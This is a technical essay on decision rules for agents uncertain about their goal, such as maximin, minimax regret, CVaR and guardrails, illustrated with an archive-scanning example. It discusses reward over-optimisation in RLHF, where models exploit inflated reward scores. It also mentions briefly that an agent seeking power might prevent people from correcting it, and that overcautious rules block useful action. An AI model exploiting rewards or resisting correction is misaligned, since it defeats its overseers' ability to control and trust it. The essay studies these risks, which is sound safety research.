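Two other rules bring in weights. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, average over the worst few percent of cases. They start from a probability distribution over reward functions, which could come from inverse reward design. Let X be a policy's performance, which varies with the reward function. Its *conditional value at risk* is

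CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of (σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α))

where E is the average over the distribution and 1 − α is the share of worst cases to include. The best σ is the boundary of that share, so the formula takes the value at the boundary and subtracts how far the cases beyond it fall short on average.

To apply this to regret, let X be minus the regret, and use the credences of 69.3%, 29.7% and 1%. In the worst 5% of cases, careful scanning has a regret of 70 in the 1% under Confidentiality and 30 in another 4% under Contents. Its average is therefore 38, compared with 48 for destructive scanning and 65 for leaving the papers alone. So the agent scans carefully, and Confidentiality no longer determines the choice.

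| Share of worst cases averaged | Scan destructively | Scan carefully | Leave the papers alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 80 | 70 | 65 |
| 5% | 48 | 38 | 65 |
| 50% | 25.4 | 30.8 | 65 |
| 100% | 12.7 | 24.5 | 45.0 |

The agent leaves the papers alone only if the share is below about 1.1%, and scans them destructively if it is above about 41%. Splitting a reading into copies makes no difference, provided the agent splits its credence too. The rule also suits lists drawn at random, because the average of the worst 5% converges as the sample grows. Maximin instead becomes more cautious, because larger samples are more likely to include readings with low credence. A reading with a 1% credence has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 10 and a 99% chance in a sample of 500.

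Brown and colleagues think that planning for the worst tail alone can still be too cautious, and mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. They therefore maximise a blend:

λ × E[X] + (1 − λ) × CVaR_α[X]

With the 5% share, the archive agent scans carefully if λ is below about 0.46 and destructively if it is higher. One suggestion is to set λ according to the application, since a mistake is likely to do less harm when a vacuum cleaner meets an unfamiliar floor pattern than when a car meets an unfamiliar object. For a finite problem with known dynamics, a linear program finds the best policy. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous problems and unknown dynamics.

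Halpern and Leung keep the worst case but multiply each regret by a weight. Applied to readings, the agent chooses the policy that achieves

min over π of (max over i of αᵢ × Regᵢ(π))

where αᵢ is the weight of reading i and the highest weight is always 1. If all the weights are 1, this is ordinary minimax regret. With the weights of 1, 1 and 0.2 from the public reading room, the regrets under Confidentiality shrink to 16, 14 and 0, and the agent scans carefully. It would leave the papers alone only if the weight of Confidentiality were above 0.93.

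After each observation, Halpern and Leung multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescale the weights so the highest is 1 again. In their example, a robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes has fallen downstairs and broken either one or ten of them. It can continue, go back, or stop and check. At first both hypotheses have a weight of 1, and the robot should check. Then a passer-by tells it that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. That observation has a probability of 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the weight of the second hypothesis falls to 0.39 and the robot should continue. An unweighted set of hypotheses would stay the same, because the evidence rules out neither one.

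If the weights come from credences, splitting one reading into two can change the choice. An agent with credences of 50% in Contents and 50% in Originals gives both a weight of 1 after rescaling, and it scans carefully. If it then divides Originals into two copies at 25% each, their weights fall to 0.5. The largest weighted regret of destructive scanning drops from 40 to 20, below the 30 of careful scanning, so the agent destroys the papers. Weights based only on likelihood avoid this, because both copies explain the evidence equally well and keep the full weight. But if the evidence fits every reading equally well, all the likelihood weights are 1. Confidentiality then affects the choice as much as it did at the start, unless someone judges how plausible it is.

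## How cautious the rules are, and whether the caution is justified

Under maximin, no gain under other readings can make up for a lower worst value. The rule therefore tends towards inaction when the agent measures values relative to what would happen if it did nothing. If the papers would otherwise stay in their boxes, destructive scanning scores +65 under Contents and −40 under Originals, careful scanning scores +35 and −10, and leaving the papers alone scores 0 under both. Maximin then favours an action over inaction only if it is an improvement under every reading, which becomes less likely as the number of readings grows. If an action has an independent 90% chance of being an improvement under each reading, its chance of being one under all of them is 35% with ten readings and 0.5% with fifty.

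Minimax regret is less prone to this because it counts a missed gain as a regret. It leads to inaction only if every action has a larger maximum regret than doing nothing, as happened when Confidentiality was added to the list.

Doing nothing is sometimes the dangerous choice. Suppose the archive's roof is about to collapse, so leaving the papers alone is worth 5 under both Contents and Originals. Maximin then selects careful scanning, which is worth at least 30. Suppose we also add Confidentiality, under which destructive scanning is worth 0, careful scanning 4 and leaving the papers alone 80. The worst values are then 0, 4 and 5, so maximin selects leaving the papers under the collapsing roof. Minimax regret still selects careful scanning, whose largest regret is 76, compared with 80 for destructive scanning and 95 for leaving the papers alone.

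### Armstrong's case against the minimum

Armstrong argues for averaging in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when someone makes it a target, and many people see it as a reason to be cautious about maximising any average of guesses.

Armstrong imagines an AI that knows every feature of the world that might matter, but not which ones do. Some features are ordinary goods, which people can trade off against each other. Others are possible necessities, such as the existence of conscious minds, without which the goods are worth nothing. A third group are dangers, such as suffering, which become disastrous below some level. Each guess about which features really count gives one reading:

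value = (sum of the goods) × (1 if every necessity is present, otherwise 0) − (sum of e^(−v) over the dangers)

where v is the level of each danger feature, and lower is worse.

Averaging and taking the minimum give similar results for the dangers, because the exponential makes an agent using either rule very averse to low levels. The rules differ more for the necessities. Suppose only one of a trillion trillion candidates is necessary. An agent that averages will risk losing one candidate for a large enough benefit, while an agent that takes the minimum treats each candidate as if it were certainly the necessary one.

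If one of the candidates is already missing, an agent that follows maximin will give up nearly all the ordinary goods, however many there are, for a tiny chance of restoring it. In the archive example, suppose that on a third reading the archive survives only if someone finds its founder's lost diary, which would be worth 100. The agent could abandon everything else to search for the diary, with a one-in-a-million chance of success. Searching is worth 1 under both Contents and Originals, and 0.0001 under the diary reading. Every other option is worth 0 under the diary reading, so maximin selects the search.

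This objection doesn't apply to minimax regret. No other option has a regret above 0.0001 under the diary reading, so the agent still scans carefully. In general, the option that minimax regret selects has a largest regret no higher than any other option's. So the agent never gives up more under one reading than it could have lost under some reading by choosing differently.

Armstrong's other argument applies to both rules. Anyone who prefers a worst-case rule presumably has a reason, such as a particular way averaging might go wrong. They could ask how bad that failure would be and how much they would give up to avoid it, then include the answers in the average. Armstrong concedes that people may be too clever for their own good when they try to write down all their trade-offs, in which case a crude minimum might be safer in practice. But he thinks a carefully built average would probably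 still be safer, because it can include most of what people know about the dangers.

### When averaging is safe

In 2019 Armstrong worked out when an agent can safely maximise an average across the readings. He imagines a robot that earns a point for each turn it spends on the left square under one reading, and on the right square under the other. Its credence in the first is 50.1%, so it goes left and stays there for ever. An agent that wanted only the right square could have endorsed this rule before it knew the credences, even though the result looks reckless, because picking one square gives each reading about an even chance of full reward, while moving back and forth wastes turns in between.

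The example works because the readings are equally easy to satisfy and neither is more likely to be given too little credence. Real goals often break both conditions. What people want is complicated, and a learning method that prefers simple explanations will give it too little credence. It may also be harder to achieve than a crude substitute, so an agent that averages over the readings will put its effort into the substitute. Armstrong thinks normalisation can correct for the difference in difficulty, with small distortions, but considers the low credence much harder to fix.

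The choice also depends on whether returns diminish. If each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the last, the robot keeps going back to both squares. Diminishing returns affect the archive agent similarly. If the value under each reading is the square root of the score in the table, the averages at a 70% credence in Contents are 7.0 for destructive scanning, 7.5 for careful scanning and 6.0 for leaving the papers alone, so the agent scans carefully.

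Finally, the risk is smaller if good compromises exist. If the robot can stand on a square worth 0.7 under one reading and 0.5 under the other, it does so, because that square averages 0.60 and committing to the left scores only 0.501.

### Missing readings and strong optimisation

Armstrong accepts that averaging fails if an important feature is missing from every reading. An AI whose possible goals mention only GDP and human survival will never pursue happiness, whether it averages over those goals or uses a worst-case rule. Worst-case rules help more when the correct reading is on the list but has too little credence, because they do not weight readings by credence.

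In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Armstrong shows that even an agent that knows only a proxy can correct for some of what is missing. Let W be the unknown difference between the true value and the proxy. If every W is as likely as its opposite, the differences cancel and the agent simply maximises the proxy. But suppose it also knows that maximising the proxy would turn out worse than some default policy. Then

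W(default) − W(maximising policy) > proxy(maximising policy) − proxy(default)

With Contents as the proxy and leaving the papers alone as the default, the right-hand side is 100 − 35 = 65. If the errors for different options are independent and equally variable, the adjustment is split equally between the two options, and the agent's estimate for destructive scanning drops below 67.5.

A commenter on the post objected that the agent would find another policy with a high proxy score. For example, the archive agent can scan destructively but keep the covers, which is worth 99.5 under Contents. If it treats that option's error as independent too, its estimate stays at 99.5 and it still pulps the pages. To avoid this, its estimates have to reflect that similar options tend to have similar errors.

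Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a more general argument that powerful optimisation is dangerous. An untrained humanoid robot will probably just fall over, but a superintelligent one that maximises an arbitrary reward will rearrange the world to increase that reward. They prove that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent that maximises a fixed reward will cause a catastrophe unless the reward contains an enormous amount of information about what the agent's designer wants.

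The amount grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome, divided by the chance that a given outcome is attainable. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes. Most outcomes are unattainable, so the designer would have to describe millions or billions of alternatives. An average over readings with fixed credences is a fixed reward, so the theorem applies to it.

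The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about any other, or only about others in the same cluster. That probably exaggerates the difficulty, since people's values have more structure. The proof also supports gentle optimisation rather than planning for the worst reading. Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent can beat the starting point with very little information about the true reward if it optimises gently enough.

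Searching for a high score also finds the plans whose scores are most wrong, so some people compare strong optimisation to an opponent. Suppose all plans are equally good and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best score among 10 plans is too high by about 15 points on average, and the best among 1,000 by about 32. But an agent that knows how large the errors are can subtract the expected excess before it chooses. The comparison therefore supports caution to the extent that the agent searches widely and misjudges its own errors, but it does not justify always assuming the worst.

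### The weights behind each rule

The minimax theorem from the theory of two-person games connects worst-case rules with averages. For a finite table, if the agent can randomise,

max over mixtures of (lowest value under any reading) = min over weights of (highest weighted average of any option)

The weights on the right are the least favourable weights, and the maximin mixture has the highest weighted average value under them. Likewise, the minimax regret mixture has the lowest weighted average regret under the least favourable weights for regret. So each worst-case choice also maximises expected value under some set of credences. In the archive case, the credence in Contents is 2/9 for maximin and 1/2 for minimax regret.

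If an agent's credence is really 70%, then on average the minimax regret mixture scores 8 points lower than destructive scanning, and the maximin mixture scores 31 points lower.

Armstrong might take the theorem as support, since it turns every worst-case choice into an average. But the weights come from the available options and their values, not from evidence about the goal:

| Situation | Weight on Contents, maximin | Weight on Contents, minimax regret |
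| --- | --- | --- |
| Original table | 22% | 50% |
| Destructive scanning is worth a million under Contents | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Conservation laboratory opens | 53% | 53% |

Raising what the agent could achieve under Contents makes it act as if Contents were almost certainly wrong. Opening a laboratory makes a maximin agent act as if Contents had become much more likely, though neither change is evidence about what "preserve" meant.

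The weights also don't fully determine the choice, because the options in the mixture tie under them. In the second row, both rules have the same weights, but maximin puts almost all the probability on leaving the papers alone, and minimax regret puts almost all of it on scanning them destructively.

Such weights make good sense in a contest with a real opponent. A commenter on Armstrong's 2021 post describes a driver crossing a minefield. The enemy has a limited number of mines and wants to hit the vehicle, so the driver should expect the mines to be where they are worst for her. This reasoning doesn't apply to the archive agent, because nobody chose the meaning of "preserve" to defeat it.

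Another defence is that the weights are a way to choose, not beliefs. An agent with no credences still has to choose somehow, and the least favourable weights come with a guarantee that arbitrary weights lack. This seems reasonable for an agent that has no idea which reading is right, but much less so for one that can defend a credence of 70%. An agent that can only narrow its credence to between 40% and 80% could let the opponent choose within that range, and maximin then selects careful scanning.

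*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes an opponent that can choose any weights but pays for moving them away from the agent's credences. An option's score is

min over weights Q of (average value under Q + β × KL(Q, P)) = −β log(average of e^(−V/β) under P)

where P is the agent's credences, V is the option's value under each reading, and KL is a standard measure of how far Q is from P. A very high β makes moving the weights too expensive, which leaves the ordinary average. As β approaches zero, the score approaches the minimum. With a 70% credence in Contents, the archive agent scans destructively if β is above about 83, scans carefully if it is between about 5 and 83, and leaves the papers alone if it is lower. When β is 50, the opponent's best reply to careful scanning is to lower the weight on Contents from 70% to 51%. Unlike the least favourable weights, these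 depend partly on the agent's evidence.

### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter combine credences with a worst case and give the agent someone to ask. Their agent starts with a large collection of *world-models*, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive. Two readings of a goal can appear as two models that predict the same observations but different rewards. The agent updates its credence in each model by Bayes' rule and then repeats the following steps:

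1. It takes the most probable models, in order, until they cover more than a share β of its belief.
2. It finds the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of those models.
3. It picks one world-model and one model of its mentor at random, according to their credences, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world.
4. If that beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero, it lets the mentor choose the action. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

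They prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance it will ask for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth ½, and the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, imagine a model that agrees with the true world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward for ever. While the event has not occurred, no observation can count against this model relative to the truth. If β is high enough to keep it in the set, any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The chance that the agent ever causes the event first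 is at most

(1 − β) / (initial credence in that model)

If the initial credence is one in a thousand, for example, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 99.999%. Designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, as long as the collection contains such a model.

The theorem applies equally to good and bad events. An agent whose mentor has never pulped a letter will probably never pulp one, but it may be just as unwilling to carry the boxes out of a flooded basement if the mentor has never done so. It then depends on the mentor to act in time.

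The performance results also hold only eventually, with no bound on how long that takes, and the calculations are far too large to carry out in general. The results assume that the agent sees its rewards. If nothing the agent observes can distinguish Contents from Originals, it may never stop asking.

Like other credence cut-offs, β can also make an agent's caution change very abruptly. With credences of 70% and 30% and no mentor, the archive agent destroys the papers if β is below 70% and leaves them alone otherwise, so it never scans them carefully.

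### Stopping before any reading loses

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures how much reward is lost by taking a different precaution. The agent improves its policy step by step according to a proxy reward, and stops as soon as a further step might reduce the true reward.

They represent each reward function as an arrow in the space of possible changes to the agent's behaviour. Two rewards at an angle of 0° rank all policies alike, and two at 180° rank them in opposite orders. Suppose the agent knows that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. A step that points directly along the proxy raises the proxy score as fast as possible. When the agent reaches a limit on what it can do, it has to turn, and the score rises more slowly. If it turns by more than 90° − θ, some reward within the allowed angle would fall. This happens when

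(gain in proxy score) / (size of the change in behaviour) < sin θ × (the fastest possible rate of gain)

For an angle of 30°, the agent stops when the proxy score rises at less than half its fastest possible rate. Just beyond that point, almost always only one of the allowed rewards falls while most of the others are still rising, so a single reading again determines when the agent stops.

Early stopping was tested on 30,400 combinations of small simulated environments and reward functions. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. Early stopping prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. If the true reward is further from the proxy than the agent assumed, the protection may fail completely.

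Besides the best stopping point on one path, Karwowski and colleagues find the policy with the best worst case overall. This policy maximises the part of the behaviour that follows the proxy, minus tan θ times the part that doesn't. Liu and colleagues' formula has the same multiplier if the correlation r is cos θ. The penalty grows quickly with doubt, since tan θ is 0.58 at 30° and 5.7 at 80°.

Stopping early is only as safe as the policy the agent starts from. If we treat the three archive options as the whole problem, the angle between Contents and Originals is about 161°, so an agent that uses Contents as its proxy but considers Originals plausible would stop before its first step. In these experiments the starting policy acts at random, which in the archive would destroy the papers a third of the time.

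### Bounding harm across plausible theories

An agent can also use the worst case only to screen actions for harm, then pursue its goal freely among those that pass. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to consulting a committee whose members each have a theory of the world. If one member is right but nobody knows which, the committee's highest estimate of harm is at least as high as the true value. The theories can include different interpretations of what counts as harm.

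To keep far-fetched theories from deciding everything, the method ranks theories by credence and keeps a theory only if its credence is at least a fraction α of the combined credence of that theory and all more probable ones. A *guardrail* then rejects any action whose chance of harm is above a threshold according to at least one of the remaining theories. If α is low enough, the correct theory will very probably never be dropped.

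For example, suppose Originals has a credence of 1%, and harm means losing what the archive was meant to preserve. The average chance of harm from destructive scanning is then 1%, which is low enough to pass a 10% threshold. But with α at 0.5%, Originals stays on the committee, so the guardrail rejects the action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions, learns from the rewards, and dies if a reward is too high. With a very low α, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. So planning for the worst plausible theory gave no clear advantage over averaging in this game. The researchers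 list limiting overcaution as an open problem, and suggest that a mentor could show the agent which actions are harmless.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design that uses an average instead. A predictor estimates the chance of harm from its beliefs as a whole. The guardrail blocks an action if its log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm) are too far above those of doing nothing. If leaving the archive under its failing roof has a 90% chance of ending in harm and moving the papers has a 50% chance, this guardrail allows the move, whereas a fixed limit of 10% would block it.

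The design still depends on the predictor's credences. Among other requirements, the predictor must not confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data logically exclude it, so that any remaining ambiguity shows up as uncertainty. The safety argument does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data.

### The cost of caution in training language models

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that taking the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models prevents the language model from exploiting an inflated score, as long as at least one reward model does not overrate the answer. The same paper warns that this can also reduce performance, as it did in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, where the minimum usually did worse than the average. Liu and colleagues' maximin policies also earned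 less true reward than ORPO in three of five environments.

Caution helps more when the scores are unreliable. Afrin and Shihab cite experiments from 2024 in which cautious ways of combining reward models greatly reduced over-optimisation, particularly when the human judgements used to train the models contained errors.

Caution may also work better if it targets unfamiliar answers instead of lowering every score. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to imitate a fixed one on familiar answers, then subtracts a penalty from an answer's score wherever the imitation is poor. The paper proves that, with enough training data and a penalty of the right size, this does better than picking the answer with the highest unpenalised score. The proof covers a simplified case in which the reward model has learned the features that matter but also rewards some that don't.

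*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained more conservatively on a fixed set of data exploited their rewards more when they were then trained on their own answers. In that second stage, the models maximised the average score of an ensemble, and they quickly found answers that some members scored too highly but others did not.

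## Learning later, and actions that cannot be undone

One simple heuristic for an agent that is unsure what matters is to prefer actions that can be undone. For example, an archivist can still scan a letter next year if it stays in its box, but not if it has been pulped.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a factory robot whose designers give it a slightly wrong reward function, then notice the mistake and correct it. The correction solves the problem if the robot has only gone to the wrong place, but it comes too late to prevent the damage if the robot has already broken expensive equipment.

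The heuristic therefore assumes that the agent will later learn more about its goal, since otherwise it would never have a reason to undo anything. So far, the archive agent has mostly had to choose without any prospect of an answer.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the agent can find out which reading is right before it touches the papers, for a fee of f points under either reading. It then scans destructively if the answer is Contents, which is worth 100 − f, and leaves the papers alone if the answer is Originals, which is worth 40 − f. If the agent does not randomise, the most it will pay depends on its rule:

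- With a credence of 70% in Contents, the expected value of asking is 82 − f. The best option without asking averages 70, so the agent pays up to 12.
- Under minimax regret, the fee is the only regret that remains after asking. The best option without asking has a largest regret of 30, so the agent pays up to 30.
- Under maximin, asking guarantees 40 − f. Leaving the papers alone guarantees 35, so the agent pays up to 5.

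An agent that maximises expected value would never pay 30 for a perfect answer. The most it would pay is 20, when its credence in Contents is 50%. A minimax regret agent that can randomise would also pay at most 20, because its best mixture already limits its regret to 20. The two figures must match because, for any credences, a perfect answer is worth the lowest average regret the agent could achieve without it, and the least favourable weights are the credences that maximise this amount.

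A maximin agent gives up little for the answer because the answer can hardly improve its guarantee. Even if it knew that Originals was right, it could get no more than 40. The delivery robot that Halpern and Leung describe is a more extreme case. If the robot continues, it gains 10,000 when one cupcake is broken and loses 10,000 when ten are. Going back is worth 0, and opening the container to count lowers the payoff by 4,999. Under minimax regret the robot opens the container, which limits its regret to 4,999 instead of a possible 10,000. Under maximin it goes back. It would give up nothing to look, because going back guarantees 0 and no answer could raise that guarantee.

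### Waiting for the answer

Sometimes an agent can't get an answer now but can wait for one. Suppose a donor's family has promised to explain what the donor wanted. Pages fade in the meantime, which lowers the score by d points under Contents and has no effect under Originals. Waiting therefore scores 100 − d under Contents and 40 under Originals.

| Rule | Highest fee, paid under both readings | Highest cost of delay, under Contents only |
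| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value, 70% credence in Contents | 12 | 17 |
| Minimax regret | 30 | 30 |
| Maximin | 5 | 65 |
| Satisficing, 75% of the best value under each reading | 10 | 25 |

Maximin gives the lowest figure in the first column and the highest in the second. The fee reduces the value under Originals, which is the worst case for an agent that knows the answer. The delay reduces only the value under Contents, which starts well above that worst case. Waiting still guarantees 40 until d reaches 60, and the agent prefers waiting to leaving the papers alone until d reaches 65.

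So this willingness to wait depends on which reading's score the delay lowers. If the boxes were in a damp room and delay lowered the score by d points under Originals only, the maximin agent would wait only if d was at most 5. The limit on d would be 40 for expected value and still 30 for minimax regret.

None of the three original options meets both of the satisficing agent's thresholds, 75 under Contents and 30 under Originals. The agent can meet both only by getting an answer, and only if doing so doesn't lower the outcome's value too much. With a threshold of 70%, careful scanning already passes under both readings, so this rule gives the agent no reason to seek an answer.

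If no answer comes, waiting has the same result as leaving the papers alone, a regret of 65 under Contents. Suppose the family replies with probability q, after a delay that lowers the value by 10, and that without a reply the agent waits until the pages are too faded to scan. The average value of waiting under Contents is then 35 + 55q. An agent that maximises expected value waits if q is at least 87%, and a minimax regret agent waits if q is at least 64%. A maximin agent waits however small q is, because it had already chosen to leave the papers alone.

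### Regret as a drop in attainable value

If the agent will learn the right reading after its first action, minimax regret is directly connected to keeping options open. The *attainable value* Aᵢ(s) of a state s under reading i is the most value, under that reading, that the agent can still reach from s. The starting state is s₀, and the state after a first action a is s_a. Aᵢ(s_a) includes any value gained or lost through the action itself.

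1. An agent that knew from the start that reading i was right would get Aᵢ(s₀).
2. An agent that takes action a, learns that reading i is right and then does as well as it can gets Aᵢ(s_a).
3. The regret of action a under reading i is therefore Aᵢ(s₀) − Aᵢ(s_a), the drop in attainable value.

Minimax regret then selects the action that achieves

min over a of (max over i of [Aᵢ(s₀) − Aᵢ(s_a)])

which is the action whose largest drop is smallest.

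If the agent can undo an action completely and without losing any value, the drop in attainable value is zero under every reading. No other action can do better under any reading, because the attainable value at the start already includes everything the agent could reach. So maximin and the expected value rule also permit such an action. All three rules agree with the heuristic if the agent will learn which reading is correct and loses nothing by keeping its options open.

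The heuristic and the formula can disagree, because the heuristic depends on whether the agent can undo an action, while the formula measures how much attainable value the action loses and under which reading. Burning a spare photocopy is irreversible, but attainable value does not drop if no reading values the copy. Leaving the boxes shut looks like the easiest choice to reverse, but the attainable value under the Contents reading falls every year as the ink fades.

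The derivation also assumes that the agent will learn the answer whatever it does. If the only record of the donors' wishes is a letter in one of the boxes, pulping the boxes could destroy the answer as well.

### Averaging over possible goals

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an agent in this position that averages over the possible goals instead of guarding against the worst one. The agent has credences over the possible reward functions and can learn nothing more about them until a person who knows the true one reveals it at a random time. From then on the agent maximises that function, so the problem is how it should act beforehand.

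They prove that the best plan balances two quantities. One is the average reward that the agent collects while it waits, and the other is the average attainable value of the state it is in when the answer comes. If the agent has the same probability p of hearing the answer at every step, it can treat the problem as an ordinary planning problem in which each state s earns

(1 − p) × (average reward in s) + p × (average attainable value from s)

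and each later step counts for 1 − p times as much as it otherwise would. This makes the problem much easier to solve, since planning with a hidden reward function is generally very hard.

The extreme cases are what we would expect. If the agent will never learn which goal is correct, it can do no better than maximise the average reward. If every state has the same average reward, the agent should consider only what it can still attain. If every state leaves it equally able to pursue the possible goals, only the reward it collects before learning the correct goal matters.

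Turner and colleagues also express the result as a penalty. The agent maximises the average reward minus p/(1 − p) times the average shortfall in attainable value, compared with what it could have attained under a default policy such as doing nothing. The multiplier is about 0.01 when p is 1% and 1 when p is 50%, so an agent that expects an answer soon should be more careful to keep its options open.

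This resembles an earlier method of Turner's, attainable utility preservation (AUP). An AUP agent pursues the reward it was given but is penalized whenever an action changes how well it could pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. The designers don't need to know the true goal, and can generate the other goals at random. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses. That could matter for safety, because an agent that tries to increase what it can achieve might stop people from correcting it, or go somewhere they can't easily reach it.

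Turner and colleagues tested AUP in two small grids, with 20 steps per episode. In one, the agent could reach its target by pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate would be stuck permanently. In the other, the agent was supposed to avoid bumping into a person who paced back and forth. The score was the true reward over the first ten steps plus the value attainable at step ten, as if the agent had learned its true goal then. The table shows how much higher AUP scored than an agent that only maximised the reward for reaching the target.

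| True goal | Advantage of AUP, crate | Advantage of AUP, person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 random goals, average | 15.6 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 random goals, share where AUP scored higher | 78% | 49% |
| Reach the target without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite of that goal | −2 | −20 |

If the agent never learns whether a reading or its exact opposite is right, no policy can do well under both. In the last row, the agent learned this early enough to pursue either one, so it lost little by avoiding the side effect at first. The results for random goals are weaker. In the grid with the person, AUP did better on only about half of them, and Turner and colleagues did not know why the two grids differed.

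Turner and colleagues have not shown that AUP is the best solution to the problem they define. Designers still have to choose what to compare each action with and whether to penalise gains, which Turner and colleagues describe as "more of an art than a science".

### Taking the worst case over goals

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, compare an average with a worst case in a similar setting. Their agent finishes its task and leaves the world in some state s′, after which others have to use what it left. It has a list of value functions V, each of which says how good s′ is for what happens next. These can belong to different people, or they can be different guesses about what one person wants. The agent's final reward includes a bonus, which they define in three ways:

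- Average: the average of V(s′), weighted by probability
- Worst case: the lowest V(s′) on the list
- No credit for improvement: the average of V(s′) or V(s₀), whichever is lower, where s₀ is the starting state

In one example, several agents enter a grid from different places to play with a doll, and they lose a point for each step they take. The first agent to play has to decide where to leave the doll. With the bonus based on the average, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. With the worst-case bonus, it shortens the walk for whichever agent has the furthest to go. With the third bonus, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others.

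The worst-case bonus is maximin, not minimax regret, because it depends on the lowest value that remains rather than the largest drop. To see how these measures differ from an average, suppose the archive agent will learn the right reading after its first action, and that waiting loses 20 points under Contents.

| First action | Attainable, Contents | Attainable, Originals | Average at 70% | Lowest | Largest drop |
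| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scan destructively | 100 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 40 |
| Scan carefully | 70 | 30 | 58 | 30 | 30 |
| Wait | 80 | 40 | 68 | 40 | 20 |

Destructive scanning has the highest average, by two points, although it leaves nothing to attain under Originals. Both worst-case measures favour waiting. If waiting reduced the attainable value by 40 points instead of 20, its largest drop would be 40, so minimax regret would select careful scanning. Its lowest attainable value would still be 40, so maximin would select waiting.

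The third bonus ignores improvements, but it gives the same result as the average here because an agent's own attainable value can't rise above the starting value if that value already counts everything the agent could do. In the doll example, by contrast, the other agents follow fixed habits, so the first agent can make them better off than they were.

A worst case over goals again lets an improbable value function determine the choice, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. The agent receives the bonus only when it finishes, so an agent that has done damage may do better by never finishing. They prove that this can't happen with the average bonus if every step has a negative reward, later steps count as much as earlier ones, and the agent has some way to finish.

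### When a worst-case rule destroys the originals

The worst-case rules, though cautious, do not always avoid irreversible actions. The minimax regret mixture for the original table gives destructive scanning a one-in-three chance. When no later answer is expected, the rule counts 40 points of destroyed originals the same as 40 points of missed opportunity.

Being able to wait for an answer doesn't necessarily remove this risk. If waiting loses 20 points under Contents, an agent that can randomise should again scan destructively with probability 1/3 and otherwise wait. Its average regret is then 13.3 under both readings, compared with a largest regret of 20 if it always waits. In general, if waiting loses d points and d is below 40, the probability of destructive scanning is d/(40 + d), so even a 5-point loss leaves an 11% chance that the papers are pulped. Someone who finds this unacceptable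 needs to assign a lower value to losing the papers or add a separate limit, such as a maximum share of the baseline that the agent may lose under any reading.

Economists have had a similar argument about endangered species, where the irreversible outcome is extinction. Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, developed the safe minimum standard, a rule to avoid extinction unless the social costs of doing so are unacceptably large. Bishop based the rule on game theory, treating the decision as a game against nature in which society limits its largest possible loss.

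Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard*, found two equally plausible games that describe the decision. The worst-case rule favours preserving the species in one game and letting it go extinct in the other. They concluded that the safe minimum standard is intuitively appealing but that game theory can't justify it.

We can use invented numbers to see how this reversal might happen. Suppose developing a habitat is worth 10 but wipes out a plant. Suppose also that a disease, if it comes, causes a loss of 100 unless the plant provides a cure. In an "insurance" game, we know that the plant contains the cure but not whether the disease will come. In a "lottery" game, we know that the disease will come but not whether the plant contains the cure.

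| Choice | Insurance: disease comes | Insurance: no disease | Lottery: plant has the cure | Lottery: plant has no cure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preserve | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Develop | −90 | 10 | −90 | −90 |

In the insurance game, the worst value is 0 for preserving and −90 for developing, so maximin preserves the plant. In the lottery game, the worst value is −100 for preserving and −90 for developing, so maximin develops the habitat. The lottery game differs only in that both choices are worth 100 less if the plant makes no difference, so maximin again breaks bonus invariance.

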